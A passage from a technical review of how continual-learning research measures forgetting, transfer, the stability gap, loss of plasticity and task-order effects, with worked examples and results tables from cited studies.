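Backward transfer and forgetting can be just as misleading when reported without learning accuracy. Riemer and colleagues also tested on Omniglot, which contains handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and treated each alphabet as a task. They compared plain training with two methods that store old examples. Their own method, meta-experience replay, trains on the stored examples again. Gradient episodic memory, from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, blocks weight changes that would raise the error on them. The table gives the results in percent. The backward change is averaged over all tasks, including the last, so it equals final accuracy minus learning accuracy, apart from rounding.

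| | Final accuracy | Learning accuracy | Backward change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 4.4 | 5.4 | −1.0 |
| Gradient episodic memory | 18.0 | 3.9 | +14.2 |
| Meta-experience replay | 75.2 | 69.1 | +6.1 |

If we looked only at backward change, gradient episodic memory would be the best of the three, and plain training would seem to barely forget. Riemer and colleagues suspected that the plain network had never learned the characters, so they tried up to 100 update steps per example to make sure it did. No variant finished above 5.5%.

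One safeguard is to test for learning before interpreting forgetting scores. *The Art of Not Forgetting A Local Learning Architecture for Continual Learning* (2026) first checks that its model predicts text better than a table of letter-pair frequencies in every domain. *Forget About It* (2025) reports learning accuracy, which it calls "acquisition", so that readers do not mistake low initial learning for retention.

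Forgetting is measured from a model's own peak accuracy, so a model that learns less has an advantage, even if it has learned something. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) compares a drop from 100% to 80% with a drop from 40% to 30%. The second model loses fewer points but a larger share of its accuracy, a quarter rather than a fifth. The paper proposes a relative rate, which divides each drop by the accuracy just after learning, and the brain MRI paper reports one too. This rate can be misleading at very low accuracy, where a fall from 2% to 1% counts as losing half.

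This makes some claims of reduced forgetting hard to interpret. *Make Domain Shift a Catastrophic Forgetting Alleviator in Class-Incremental Learning* gave each task in CIFAR-100 its own visual style and found that most methods forgot far less. For Learning without Forgetting, the forgetting measure fell from 49.4 to 23.5 points, but average incremental accuracy also fell, from 50.5% to 48.0%. The paper's explanation is that the restyled images were harder to classify from the second task on, so the model started those tasks from a lower accuracy. Part of the reduction in forgetting must then come from the model having less accuracy to lose. Lower starting accuracy probably doesn't explain all of the reduction, because the paper also found much less forgetting on the first task alone, and iCaRL improved on both measures.

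Forgetting can also rise while a method gets better. In Chaudhry and colleagues' MNIST test, path integral, a weight-protecting penalty, had a final accuracy of 57.6%. Adding ten stored images per old digit raised this to 78.7%. Forgetting rose from 11 to 24 points, but intransigence fell from 80 to 5. A researcher who tuned the method to minimise forgetting would have rejected the stored images.

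*New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (2023) shows that in class-incremental tests, even a classifier that guesses at random appears to forget as classes accumulate, so some measured forgetting is not loss of knowledge.

### Forward transfer and its baseline

Earlier training can also help with tasks that the model has not reached. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure this with forward transfer, which uses the entries just to the right of the diagonal:

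FWT = ((R[1,2] − b_2) + … + (R[T−1,T] − b_T)) / (T − 1)

Here b_j is the accuracy on task j of the same network with its random initial weights. In a class-incremental test, all those matrix entries are zero, so the formula returns the negative of the baseline and doesn't measure transfer.

Where the measure applies, the result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a network trained on digits at some angles scores 40% on digits at a new angle. Its forward transfer is 30 points if the baseline is an untrained network that scores 10%, but only 5 points if the baseline is a pretrained starting model that already scores 35%. The study of small language models uses its starting model as the baseline, which is sensible there, but its forward transfer is not comparable with forward transfer measured against random weights.

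An untrained baseline is also noisy. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's scrambled-digit tasks, one untrained network's accuracy ranged from 5.2% to 13.9% across tasks, where guessing would give about 10%. They computed a forward transfer of 0.9 points for plain training on those tasks. Averaging the baseline over several untrained networks would make such a small number easier to interpret. Mai and colleagues subtract no baseline, so a network that guesses among ten classes would get a forward transfer of about 10 points.

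The formula also misses help from earlier tasks that appears only once training on the new task begins. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's full matrices include results for a method that uses a separate network for each task, with each new network starting as a copy of the last one trained. Accuracy just after learning rose from 18% on the first task to 54% on the twelfth. The tasks are all scramblings of the same digits and should be about equally hard, so the copied weights probably explain the rise. Forward transfer is still exactly zero, because each network stays untrained until its own task arrives.

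For this reason, Ke and Liu favour a different version, which averages R[j,j] minus the accuracy of a model trained on task j alone and so measures transfer after learning. This measure equals average intransigence against a single-task reference, with the sign reversed.

### Plotting learning against forgetting

Any two of final accuracy, learning accuracy and backward transfer determine the third, so reporting two is enough to separate forgetting from poor learning of new tasks. *Recent Advances of Continual Learning in Computer Vision* (Qu, Rahmani and colleagues, 2021) lists average accuracy, forgetting, intransigence, backward transfer and forward transfer. It omits learning accuracy, but readers can calculate it from average accuracy and backward transfer. Telling a poor learner from a hard task still requires a reference accuracy on each new task. The forgetting measure is also useful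 when accuracy on a task improves after the model first learns it.

The natural way to display these numbers is a plot with learning accuracy on the vertical axis and the loss on earlier tasks on the horizontal axis. If the loss is backward transfer with the sign reversed, all methods with the same final accuracy lie on a straight line with slope (T − 1)/T. Learner B is at 0 on the horizontal axis and 81.3 on the vertical, and A is on the same line at 16.5 and 92.3. Methods on higher lines have higher final accuracy, so the plot shows the ranking by final accuracy as well as the learning accuracy and loss that the ranking leaves out.

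In a comparison by Szűcs and colleagues, two strategies had nearly the same average accuracy but differed greatly in learning and forgetting. The study tested seven ways of choosing which examples people should label, on recordings of muscle signals split into five tasks. One strategy picks the examples that the model is least certain about, and another picks examples unlike those already labelled. With simple replay, they finished sixth and seventh, at 44.9% and 44.1%. The uncertainty strategy had a learning accuracy of 60.2% and forgot 20.8 points, the least of all seven, while the other had a learning accuracy of 86.6% and forgot 53.1 points, the most.

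Szűcs and colleagues plot plasticity against stability, but they define stability as learning accuracy minus forgetting. With five tasks, final accuracy is roughly learning accuracy minus four fifths of forgetting, so their stability measure is close to final accuracy. The two strategies differ by 6 points on this measure but by 32 points on forgetting.

*Material-Timescale Matching in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks for Continual Myoelectric Decoding* (2026) plots adaptation gain against forgetting for six models that decode muscle signals, each based on a different kind of electronic memory component. Longer memory could reduce forgetting, but it did not determine which model had the best overall accuracy because, as the plot shows, the models also differed in how much they gained from each new session.

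When two methods tie on final accuracy, the better choice depends on the use. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommend the one with larger backward and forward transfer. By the identity, the one with larger backward transfer always has lower learning accuracy, so their rule favors B over A. B suits a system whose old tasks matter most, while A is better if the next task matters more. Chaudhry and colleagues, who plot forgetting against intransigence, also call the choice application-specific when one method is better at retaining and another at learning.

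The separate numbers also show where a method has room to improve. In *A Plasticity-Aware Method for Continual Self-Supervised Learning in Remote Sensing*, Möllenbrok, Rasti and Demir (2025) trained networks on aerial photographs in five tasks of nine classes. When the model was told the task, sequential fine-tuning ended at 91.9% accuracy, with 3.4 points of forgetting and 2.4 of intransigence. An existing method, CaSSLe, ended at 92.4%, with 0.7 points of forgetting and 4.1 of intransigence. Their own method had the highest accuracy, 93.0%, although it was best on neither measure, with 1.1 points of forgetting and 3.2 of intransigence. In the class-incremental version, all three methods forgot about 2 points or less but fell 12 to 14 points short of the reference on the last task. They concluded that further work on this problem should focus mainly on learning the new classes rather than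 on forgetting.

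## When is a fall in accuracy not forgetting?

Backward transfer and the forgetting measure both compare a task's final accuracy with an earlier one, so anything that lowers the final accuracy counts as forgetting, even when the network has lost nothing. In a class-incremental test, for example, old tasks get harder with every new class, and the output layer can come to favour the newest classes while the layers below it still separate the old ones. The accuracy matrix can also miss forgetting, because accuracy sometimes drops sharply and recovers between two tests. A network can also slowly become worse at learning, which lowers the average accuracy even if it forgets nothing.

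### Old tasks get harder as classes arrive

Masana and colleagues object to using the forgetting measure in class-incremental tests because it counts the growing difficulty of old tasks as forgetting. Researchers designed the measure for tests that tell the model which task it faces, where old tasks stay equally hard. Masana and colleagues therefore compare methods by accuracy on all seen tasks, but this accuracy can't show how much of a fall is due to forgetting either.

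Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, deal with this by holding the set of possible answers fixed. Write C[i,k] for the cumulative accuracy on the first k tasks after training on the i-th. The calculation goes as follows:

1. After training on task i, record the network's score for every class on every test image.
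2. For each k up to i, take the test images of the first k tasks. For each image, pick the highest-scoring class among the classes of those k tasks only. C[i,k] is the share of correct answers.
3. After the last task, subtract C[T,k] from the best value that C[i,k] reached at any step. The mean of these drops over k = 1 to T − 1 is the cumulative forgetting.

Restricting the classes the network can choose from requires no extra training, because the scores for a hundred classes include the scores for any ten of them. Suppose the first task contains trout and shark, the second contains buses, and the network scores a photograph of a trout at 2.1 for trout, 1.4 for shark and 2.6 for bus. In the ordinary test, the network wrongly answers bus. C[2,1] excludes bus as an option, so the network answers trout, which is correct.

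Here is an invented example with three tasks of equal size, in percent:

| | R, task 1 | R, task 2 | R, task 3 | C, first task | C, first two tasks | C, all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 90 | | | 90 | | |
| After task 2 | 66 | 74 | | 88 | 70 | |
| After task 3 | 52 | 56 | 66 | 87 | 69 | 58 |

Seen-task accuracy falls from 90% to 58%, and the forgetting measure is (38 + 18) / 2 = 28 points, but cumulative forgetting is only (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 points. The network still distinguishes the first task's classes from each other almost as well as when it learned them. Its errors come mostly from confusing them with classes from later tasks.

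Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, using replay with different numbers of stored images:

| Stored images per class | Forgetting measure | Cumulative forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 69.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 56.0 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 28.8 | 0.4 |

They conclude that forgetting is not the main cause of the fall in accuracy in class-incremental learning. The evidence supports this for replay, but all of these networks had stored examples, so they provide little evidence about sequential fine-tuning. Low cumulative forgetting can also reflect poor learning. With five stored images per class, the final accuracy was 19.1%, so the later values of C had little room to drop. Because C pools several tasks, a gain on one can hide a loss on another. Restricting the answers also removes any bias towards newer classes, but people using the model would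 still experience that bias.

### Classes that never met in training

If replay networks forget so little, something else must keep their accuracy far below that of jointly trained networks. One possible cause is cross-task confusion, the difficulty of separating classes that the network never learned together. For example, if task 1 contains red squares and blue squares, and task 2 contains red circles and blue circles, a network can solve each task using colour alone. Telling all four classes apart also requires shape, which a network trained on one task at a time does not need to learn.

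Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing two versions of replay. Both train on the new task mixed with stored images. The first computes its training error over all classes seen so far, which pushes the network to separate classes from different tasks. The second computes the error within each task, as if the model were given the task, so nothing pushes the network to learn shape in the example above. After each task, both versions freeze everything except the output layer and retrain that layer on an equal number of stored images per class. The two therefore differ only in what the lower layers learned. The table gives the final accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks.

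| | 20 stored images per class | All old images stored |
|---|---|---|
| Error over all classes seen so far | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| Error within each task | 34.8 | 56.6 |

Learning to separate classes across tasks adds about 10 points when all old images are available, and about 6 points with twenty stored images per class. Storing every image adds about 22 points even to the version that never learns to separate tasks, so cross-task confusion is real but explains a minority of the gap to full access. It matters more with shorter tasks. With the data split into 20 tasks, the gain from learning to separate classes grew to about 15 points when all old images were available. With only five stored images per class, there was no gain.

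Splitting class-incremental accuracy into two parts helps show where the remaining errors come from. Task-inference accuracy is the share of images for which the predicted class belongs to the correct task, even if the class itself is wrong. Task-aware accuracy is the share of images the model classifies correctly when told the task. A model with high task-aware accuracy and low task-inference accuracy classifies well within each task but often assigns images to the wrong task.

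In their experiments, both numbers rose as the store grew. The advantage in task inference from training across tasks stopped growing at about 50 images per class, while accuracy within tasks kept improving. They argue that better features for each task, helped by transfer between tasks, would now reduce errors more than further work on separating tasks. This inference is indirect because they used the cumulative measure to rule out forgetting and did not measure transfer separately.

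### When the output layer is wrong and the features are intact

In a classification network, the lower layers, often called the backbone, turn an image into a list of numbers called features. The output layer, or head, combines those features into one score per class. Either part can cause a wrong answer. Davari, Asadi and colleagues give an extreme example in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022). If later training only shuffled the order of the features, the old output layer would fail completely, although the network would have lost no information.

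A milder version is a bias towards the newest classes, which Masana and colleagues call "task-recency bias". The features may still separate trout from shark, but a new class scores higher than either.

A linear probe tests the features separately from the old output layer. The evaluator freezes the backbone, replaces the old output layer with a new one trained on the task's original training data, and measures test accuracy. If the probe does well where the old output layer fails, the features still contain the information needed for the task.

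Davari and colleagues applied probes to a model trained on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, telling the model which task it faced. After sequential fine-tuning, accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8% with the old output layer, but a probe reached 64.8%. The table gives the averages over all ten tasks at the end of training.

| | Old output layer | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 35.5 | 70.8 |
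| Replay, 20 stored images per class | 65.2 | 76.4 |

Measured with the probe, the advantage of replay shrinks from about 30 points to 6. The probe also changes conclusions about network size. Making the network four times wider barely changed first-task accuracy after fine-tuning when measured with the old output layer (20.8% to 21.2%), but it raised probe accuracy from 64.8% to 70.5%.

One objection to using a probe is that it trains on the old task's data again, so good general features might let it do well on a task that the network has entirely forgotten or never saw. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) test this objection in two ways in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, using 20 tasks of five classes each from MiniImageNet, a set of photographs.

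One is to divide the loss by what the network gained from the task in the first place:

relative forgetting = (R[j,j] − R[i,j]) / (R[j,j] − R[j−1,j])

Here i is a later step, and the accuracies come from either the network's own output or a probe. Suppose the output layer scores 20% on a task before training (chance for five classes), 80% just after training and 25% later. It has lost 55 of the 60 points it gained, or 92%. A probe on the same network might score 60%, 75% and 62% at those times. It has lost only 13 points, but that is 87% of the 15 it gained. In their experiments, relative forgetting was similarly severe for probes and output layers on all but the first few tasks.

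Their other test is a control network trained on the same sequence without task j. It can't have forgotten task j, so its probe accuracy on that task shows how much a network learns about it from the other tasks. By the end of the sequence, the original network's probe accuracy was almost the same as the control's for every task. The apparently robust memory of the early tasks consisted mostly of features that a network also learns from other tasks.

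These results are compatible with those of Davari and colleagues. Ordinary probe accuracy measures how well the network would do on an old task after retraining only one layer, while the control is needed to find out whether the network kept anything from learning that particular task. Forgetting features also hurts future learning. When Hess, Verwimp and colleagues combined features from copies of the network saved after each task, the combined features worked substantially better on an unseen task than the final network's features did.

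Recent work on language models finds the same split between output and features. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of text-classification tasks, then retuned only the output layer. They averaged final accuracy over three models and five groups of datasets, and joint training reached 96.4%. The methods in the last three rows of the table use replay or distillation, which trains the model to reproduce its own earlier outputs.

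| | Original output layer | Retuned output layer | Share of the gap to joint training closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 11.1 | 74.7 | 74.6% |
| L2KD | 40.7 | 95.6 | 98.5% |
| LAMOL_KD | 40.6 | 94.1 | 96.0% |
| PCLL | 41.6 | 94.5 | 96.6% |

The last column divides the improvement from retuning by the original gap. For fine-tuning, retuning recovers 63.7 of 85.3 points. The remaining 21.7 points probably reflect damage to the features, which replacing the output layer can't repair. That damage was close to zero on one dataset of relations between entities and about 44 points on another.

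In practice, L2KD needs a fix to its output layer, and fine-tuning needs protection for the backbone as well. The retuned figures are optimistic because Kim and colleagues retuned the output layer separately before testing each task, which may also remove some of the difficulty of telling tasks apart. In a more realistic version, they retuned once per checkpoint using roughly one stored example per class, and final accuracy rose by an average of 23.8 points across four combinations of dataset and method.

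### Collapse and recovery between two tests

Testing only at the end of each task can miss a sudden drop in accuracy on old tasks just after the switch to a new one. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested after every training step to expose this drop. They called the drop and the partial or full recovery after it the "stability gap".

Min-ACC is the average, over earlier tasks, of the lowest accuracy each task reached at any test after the model learned it. In an experiment that split MiniImageNet into 20 tasks and used replay in the class-incremental setting, final accuracy was 32.9% but min-ACC was 0.5%, so at some point the network got almost every image of a typical earlier task wrong. Tasks may reach their minima at different times, so min-ACC is a pessimistic bound that may be lower than the average accuracy at any single moment.

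Measured min-ACC depends heavily on how often the evaluator tests, because sparser tests can miss a drop in accuracy. On handwritten digits in five tasks, min-ACC was 73.0% when testing after every step, 77.4% every ten steps and 91.3% every hundred. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, testing every hundred steps missed one task's fall to zero accuracy in two of five seeds.

The gap also grows when consecutive tasks differ more. In a test with three tasks, each rotating the digits further than the last, increasing the rotation from 10 to 80 degrees per task reduced final accuracy by 6.6 points and min-ACC by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

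De Lange and colleagues propose that replay doesn't prevent the drop because the network already classifies the stored examples well when a new task starts, so training on them produces almost no correction. On this account, the first updates come almost entirely from the new task and reduce accuracy on the old tasks. Errors on the stored examples then rise, so replay produces larger corrections and the network relearns what it lost.

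If this explanation is right, better replay alone will not prevent the drop in accuracy. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) gave the network all the data from past tasks, and accuracy on the first task still fell severely at each task switch. They argue for also changing the path that training takes through the possible weights, since earlier work suggests that a path without the drop usually exists. Their first attempt, combining replay with a method that blocks harmful updates, showed no clear and consistent benefit.

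The stability gap also occurs outside image classification. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) lists earlier reports of it in language models that continue their pre-training, and even when all tasks come from the same distribution. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) trained four algorithms on three versions of a balancing task and let them keep practising all earlier versions. In curves averaged over 50 seeds, every algorithm's performance dropped sharply after at least one switch, then partly or fully recovered.

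Whether the gap matters depends on how people use the model. If they only use copies saved at the end of each task, low accuracy between saves doesn't affect them, and the accuracy matrix shows the performance they get. If the model answers questions or controls a machine while it trains, the periods of lowest accuracy matter, and an attacker who can influence the incoming data might trigger them deliberately.

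Testing after every step takes a lot of compute. In the MiniImageNet experiment, each task takes about 200 steps and has 500 test images. Testing all seen tasks at every step would mean classifying 21 million images, compared with 105,000 when testing only at the ends of tasks. Roughly a million images pass through the network in training. De Lange and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the burden:

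- Test less often. Since the drop comes right after a switch, it makes sense to save the frequent tests for that period. Pusch and colleagues tested every 15 steps for the first 30,000 steps of each task and every 250 steps afterwards.
- Use fewer test images. A thousand per task approximated the full test set well. A hundred did not: on MiniImageNet, the largest drop they measured within a hundred steps rose from 64.2 to 71.6 points. Extremes of noisy measurements exaggerate the true extremes.
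- Test a saved copy on separate hardware while training continues.

### When the network itself learns less well

A falling average can also come from the newest tasks, if the network has lost plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this loss in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using a sequence of tasks of constant difficulty. In each task, the network had to distinguish a new pair of photograph classes, such as cats and houses. Their networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear model or worse.

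Because the tasks stayed equally hard on average, the decline by itself showed a loss of learning ability. Most benchmarks don't guarantee equal difficulty, so Dohare and colleagues added a control for their second experiment. They started with five classes of CIFAR-100 and added five at a time, keeping all the old training images available so that forgetting would not interfere. At each stage they compared the network with a freshly initialised one trained on the same classes. The task was equally hard for both networks, so any difference came from the first network's earlier training.

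Earlier training helped the continually trained network at first, but after 40 classes it fell behind one trained from scratch, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. An algorithm that keeps reinitialising a small fraction of little-used units removed this gap.

Comparing a trained network with a fresh one isolates loss of plasticity better than intransigence does. Intransigence is a learner's shortfall against a jointly trained reference model. A learner can fall short because it lacks old data or because a penalty restricts changes to its weights, without any loss of plasticity. To separate these causes in an ordinary sequence of tasks, an evaluator can copy the network before a new task, switch off the copy's protection against forgetting, and train the copy and a fresh network on the same new data for the same time, with both choosing among the same classes. If the copy learns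 less well than the fresh network, its earlier training has made it worse at learning. If the copy learns well but the protected network does not, the protection is causing the shortfall.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, similarly used a copy, but trained it on a task that never appears in the sequence. They trained language models on eight languages in turn, over and over. After each full cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its error fell, and discarded it. Because the held-out task is always the same, the tasks in the sequence don't need to be equally hard.

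All the models tested, which ranged from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The decline started later in larger models, after the first cycle at 12 million parameters and after the seventh at 83 million. The fitted curve implies that doubling a model's size lets it train on about 1.8 times as many tasks before the decline starts.

The study also shows that the measurement is sensitive to language order. Models did better on Vietnamese right after English than right after Japanese, and these differences often hid the much smaller effect of plasticity loss. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues therefore ran their additional tests only after languages that help about equally with Vietnamese. They also compared each model with its own first cycle, not with a fresh network, so a model that got worse over later cycles might still learn Vietnamese faster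 than a fresh network would.

Three of the smaller models lost plasticity even when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. A decline therefore doesn't prove that switching tasks caused it. Showing that it did requires running the same test on a network trained on the mixture.

### Matching the symptom to the measurement

| Symptom | Possible causes | Measurement that separates them |
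|---|---|---|
| Seen-task accuracy falls steadily in a class-incremental test | More classes to choose from, or loss of old distinctions | Cumulative accuracy on fixed sets of classes |
| The model does well when told the task and badly otherwise | Cross-task confusion, or an output layer biased towards new classes | Task-inference accuracy before and after retraining the output layer on equal numbers of images per class |
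| Old tasks fail at the output | A mismatched output layer, or damaged features | Linear probe, compared with a control network that skipped the task |
| Accuracy looks stable at task ends, but the model fails at times during training | The stability gap | Frequent tests after each switch, and the lowest accuracy on each task |
| Accuracy on new tasks declines along the sequence | Harder tasks, protection that restricts learning, or loss of plasticity | An unprotected copy and a fresh network trained on the same new data, or the same held-out task at intervals |

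## How much does the order of the tasks change the result?

Changing the order of the same tasks can change a method's scores by more than switching to another method does. The size of the effect varies a lot between experiments, and in the most thorough one almost all of it came from which task was first. Two runs with different orders also differ in their random choices, which alone can separate their scores by several points, so the gap between two such runs is not a reliable measure of the effect of order.

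### Rerunning the same order as a control

In *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, Samuel Bell and Neil Lawrence trained networks on sets of three tasks, each of which was to sort images of striped patterns into two categories. Compared with the first task, the second shifted the angle of the stripes and the third shifted their spacing. The networks learned each set in two orders, which started with the same task and swapped the other two.

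Bell and Lawrence used 21 sets. They chose this number with a power analysis, which used a pilot experiment to estimate how many samples they needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. They discarded the pilot data before the main experiment and gave every run its own seed. On average, forgetting was 11 percentage points higher and accuracy 6 points lower under one order than under the other. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

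With three tasks, the identity linking final accuracy to backward transfer implies that 11 points of extra forgetting lower final accuracy by about two thirds as much, or 7 points, which is close to the actual drop of 6 points. The worse order therefore made the network forget more, but the network learned each new task about as well as in the better order.

Averaging over 21 sets cancels much of the training noise but doesn't show how large the noise is. Bell and Lawrence measured the noise in another experiment, with 14 sets of six random tasks. For each set, they trained a baseline, a control that repeated the same order with a new seed, and a run with a different random order. The control differed from the baseline by 0.5 points in forgetting and by 5 points in accuracy (standard deviation 6 points). The reordered run differed from the baseline by more than the control did on both measures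 (p = 0.012 for each).

Order had an effect beyond chance, but the noise in accuracy was about as large as the 6-point gap in the three-task experiment. The two numbers come from different tasks, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, someone who trained once on each of two orders and saw a 6-point difference could not tell whether the order had caused it.

Experiments without such a control are harder to interpret. In *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation*, Nag, Raghavan and Narayanan (2026) trained four methods on 50 random orders in each of four domains: images, text, graphs and numerical regression. Final performance varied by 2% to 22%, depending on the method and domain. A replay method called strong experience replay had a standard deviation of 5.6 points over 120 orders.

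Keeping the random seed fixed, as in this comparison, doesn't remove the noise. Two networks with the same seed start from the same weights, but once they see different data, their training diverges in ways that have little to do with the merits of either order. Some of the 5.6 points is therefore chance, and only reruns of the same order would show how much.

### All 24 orders of four driving tasks

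Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, measured the effect of task order alongside noise. Their networks predicted where a road user would end up from its recent path, the surrounding traffic and a map. The four tasks were urban merges, highway merges, intersections and roundabouts. The urban merge task had only 5,378 recorded paths, 10 to 25 times fewer than the others.

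Four tasks have 24 possible orders, and Li and colleagues trained on all of them. They used four methods and three runs for each combination of order and method, which makes 288 runs. One method was sequential fine-tuning. The other three each stored 2,000 old records:

- Dark experience replay trains the network to reproduce its own earlier outputs on the stored records.
- SyReM replays selected records and blocks updates that would raise the average error on the stored ones.
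- GSM stores records separately for each past task and limits updates that conflict with any of them.

R[i,j] is an error in this study, so lower is better. The study used two error measures. One was the distance in metres between the true endpoint and the nearest predicted one. The other was the miss rate, the percentage of cases in which even the nearest prediction was too far off. The current-task error is the mean of R[i,i] and corresponds to learning accuracy. Backward transfer has the opposite sign from usual, so a negative value means the network improved on earlier tasks.

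For each measure, they divided the total variation among the 288 results into four parts:

1. Average the 12 runs under each order. The spread of these 24 averages is the part due to order.
2. Average the 72 runs of each method. The spread of these four averages is the part due to method.
3. Average the three runs for each combination of order and method. Any spread among these 96 averages that order and method do not explain separately is the interaction, which is large when different methods suit different orders.
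4. Compare the three runs for each combination with their own average. Their spread is training noise.

They also calculated how much of the order part came from the identity of the first task. The table gives the shares in percent.

| | Order | Of which first task | Method | Interaction | Training noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-task error, distance | 71.3 | 69.6 | 1.3 | 11.3 | 16.0 |
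| Current-task error, miss rate | 64.6 | 58.3 | 1.7 | 10.3 | 23.4 |
| Backward transfer, distance | 76.3 | 75.7 | 0.9 | 9.7 | 13.1 |
| Backward transfer, miss rate | 91.3 | 89.8 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Current-task error without the first stage, distance | 25.6 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 20.2 | 52.0 |
| Current-task error without the first stage, miss rate | 23.8 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 24.3 | 49.2 |

In the first four rows, task order accounts for 65% to 91% of the variation, and the choice of first task accounts for 90% to 99% of that share. The average current-task distance error ranged from 0.97 to 6.92 metres across orders, while the averages of the four methods differed by at most 0.62 metres.

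The last two rows leave out the error on the first task, which the network learns without any earlier training. In these rows, training noise makes up about half of the variation and task order about a quarter. Even if order had no effect, averages of a few noisy runs would differ somewhat, and Li and colleagues' formula for chance would put order's share at about 6%. Order therefore has some effect, but it is no larger than the difference a rerun makes.

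This seems to conflict with Bell and Lawrence, who found a large effect even though both of their orders started with the same task. They designed their tasks to differ in specific ways and trained without protection against forgetting, so their tasks may interfere with each other more. Li and colleagues tested one network on one set of four tasks, so their percentages would probably differ for other networks and tasks.

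### A bad start that looks like improvement

The first task mattered so much because the networks could not learn the urban merge task from scratch. The table gives average distance errors in metres, grouped by the first task. Each row is an average over 72 runs.

| First task | Recorded paths | Error on it just after learning | Current-task error | Backward transfer | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
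| Urban merge | 5,378 | 21.52 | 6.25 | −12.23 | 1.28 |
| Highway merge | 50,905 | 2.77 | 1.81 | −0.12 | 1.52 |
| Intersection | 134,269 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.52 | 1.50 |
| Roundabout | 103,540 | 1.32 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 1.48 |

Starting with the urban merge gives very high current-task error but by far the best backward transfer. It also gives the lowest final error, although by a small margin.

The backward transfer of −12.23 is mostly recovery from the failed start. Li and colleagues compute backward transfer at every stage, unlike Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, who compute it once at the end. After each new task, they take the mean change in error on all earlier tasks, and then they average these means over the stages. For four tasks this is

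BWT = (D_2 + D_3 + D_4) / 3

where D_r is the mean of R[r,i] − R[i,i] over the r − 1 tasks before the r-th. The reference error on the first task, R[1,1], appears in all three terms. It has full weight in D_2, half in D_3 and a third in D_4, so its total weight is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 11/18

The second task's reference error has weight 5/18 and the third's has 2/18. When the urban merge comes first, its reference error of 21.52 metres contributes about 13.2 metres to the total reference of 13.69 metres. The average error at later stages is only 1.46 metres, and subtracting the total reference from it gives −12.23 metres.

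A smaller weight than 11/18 would reduce the problem but not remove it. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's version, each earlier task has weight 1/3, and the same failed start would still add roughly 7 metres of apparent improvement. Backward change measured in accuracy has the same weakness. In Riemer and colleagues' Omniglot test, gradient episodic memory had the best backward change after learning almost nothing at first.

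This distorts the comparison of methods. GSM had the best backward transfer in distance, −3.33 metres, but sequential fine-tuning was within 0.03 metres of it. Li and colleagues resampled the three runs in each combination 5,000 times to test how secure such a lead was. GSM was best in 51% of the resamples and fine-tuning in 46%. GSM's lead came entirely from the six orders that started with the urban merge.

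The final error was much more decisive:

| | Final distance error (metres) | Final miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SyReM | 1.08 | 9.2 |
| GSM | 1.43 | 15.9 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 1.63 | 17.2 |
| Dark experience replay | 1.63 | 17.8 |

SyReM had the lowest final error, with a resampling probability of 1.00 on both measures. When Li and colleagues left out the six orders that start with the urban merge, SyReM also led on current-task error and backward transfer. Those two measures use the error just after learning, so the failed starts had hidden SyReM's clear lead on them, but not on final error.

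### Task size and the choice of starting point

The error on the urban merge just after learning it was 21.52 metres when it came first, and 3.30, 1.87 and 1.18 metres when it came second, third and fourth. The network apparently learned general skills from the other tasks that it could not learn from the urban merge's few examples alone. The experiment doesn't show whether the small number of examples is the only reason for the difference, because the urban merge also had the most unusual distribution of speeds.

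*A continual learning survey* (2019) reports a similar effect of task size for one method. It split iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things, into ten tasks of 645 to 65,897 training images. Synaptic intelligence, which penalizes changes to important weights, learned very unstably when the first task was amphibians (about 5,000 images), but was stable and competitive with similar methods when it was birds (about 66,000). The method estimates each weight's importance during training, and overfitting to a small first task may spoil these estimates.

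A small task later in the sequence can also reduce accuracy on earlier tasks. In the survey, accuracy on earlier tasks dipped for several methods when the networks learned the 645 images of fungi. For elastic weight consolidation, the dip occurred at the fungi task in all three orders, even though the task's position changed.

A large first task can raise final accuracy considerably. Masana and colleagues compared CIFAR-100 sequences that start with ten classes and with fifty, storing 2,000 images in both cases. When every layer but the last was frozen after the first task, the network's final accuracy was 11.3% with ten starting classes and 39.8% with fifty. Features learned from half of the classes work fairly well for the other half, so the frozen network has little left to learn.

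### Similarity between tasks

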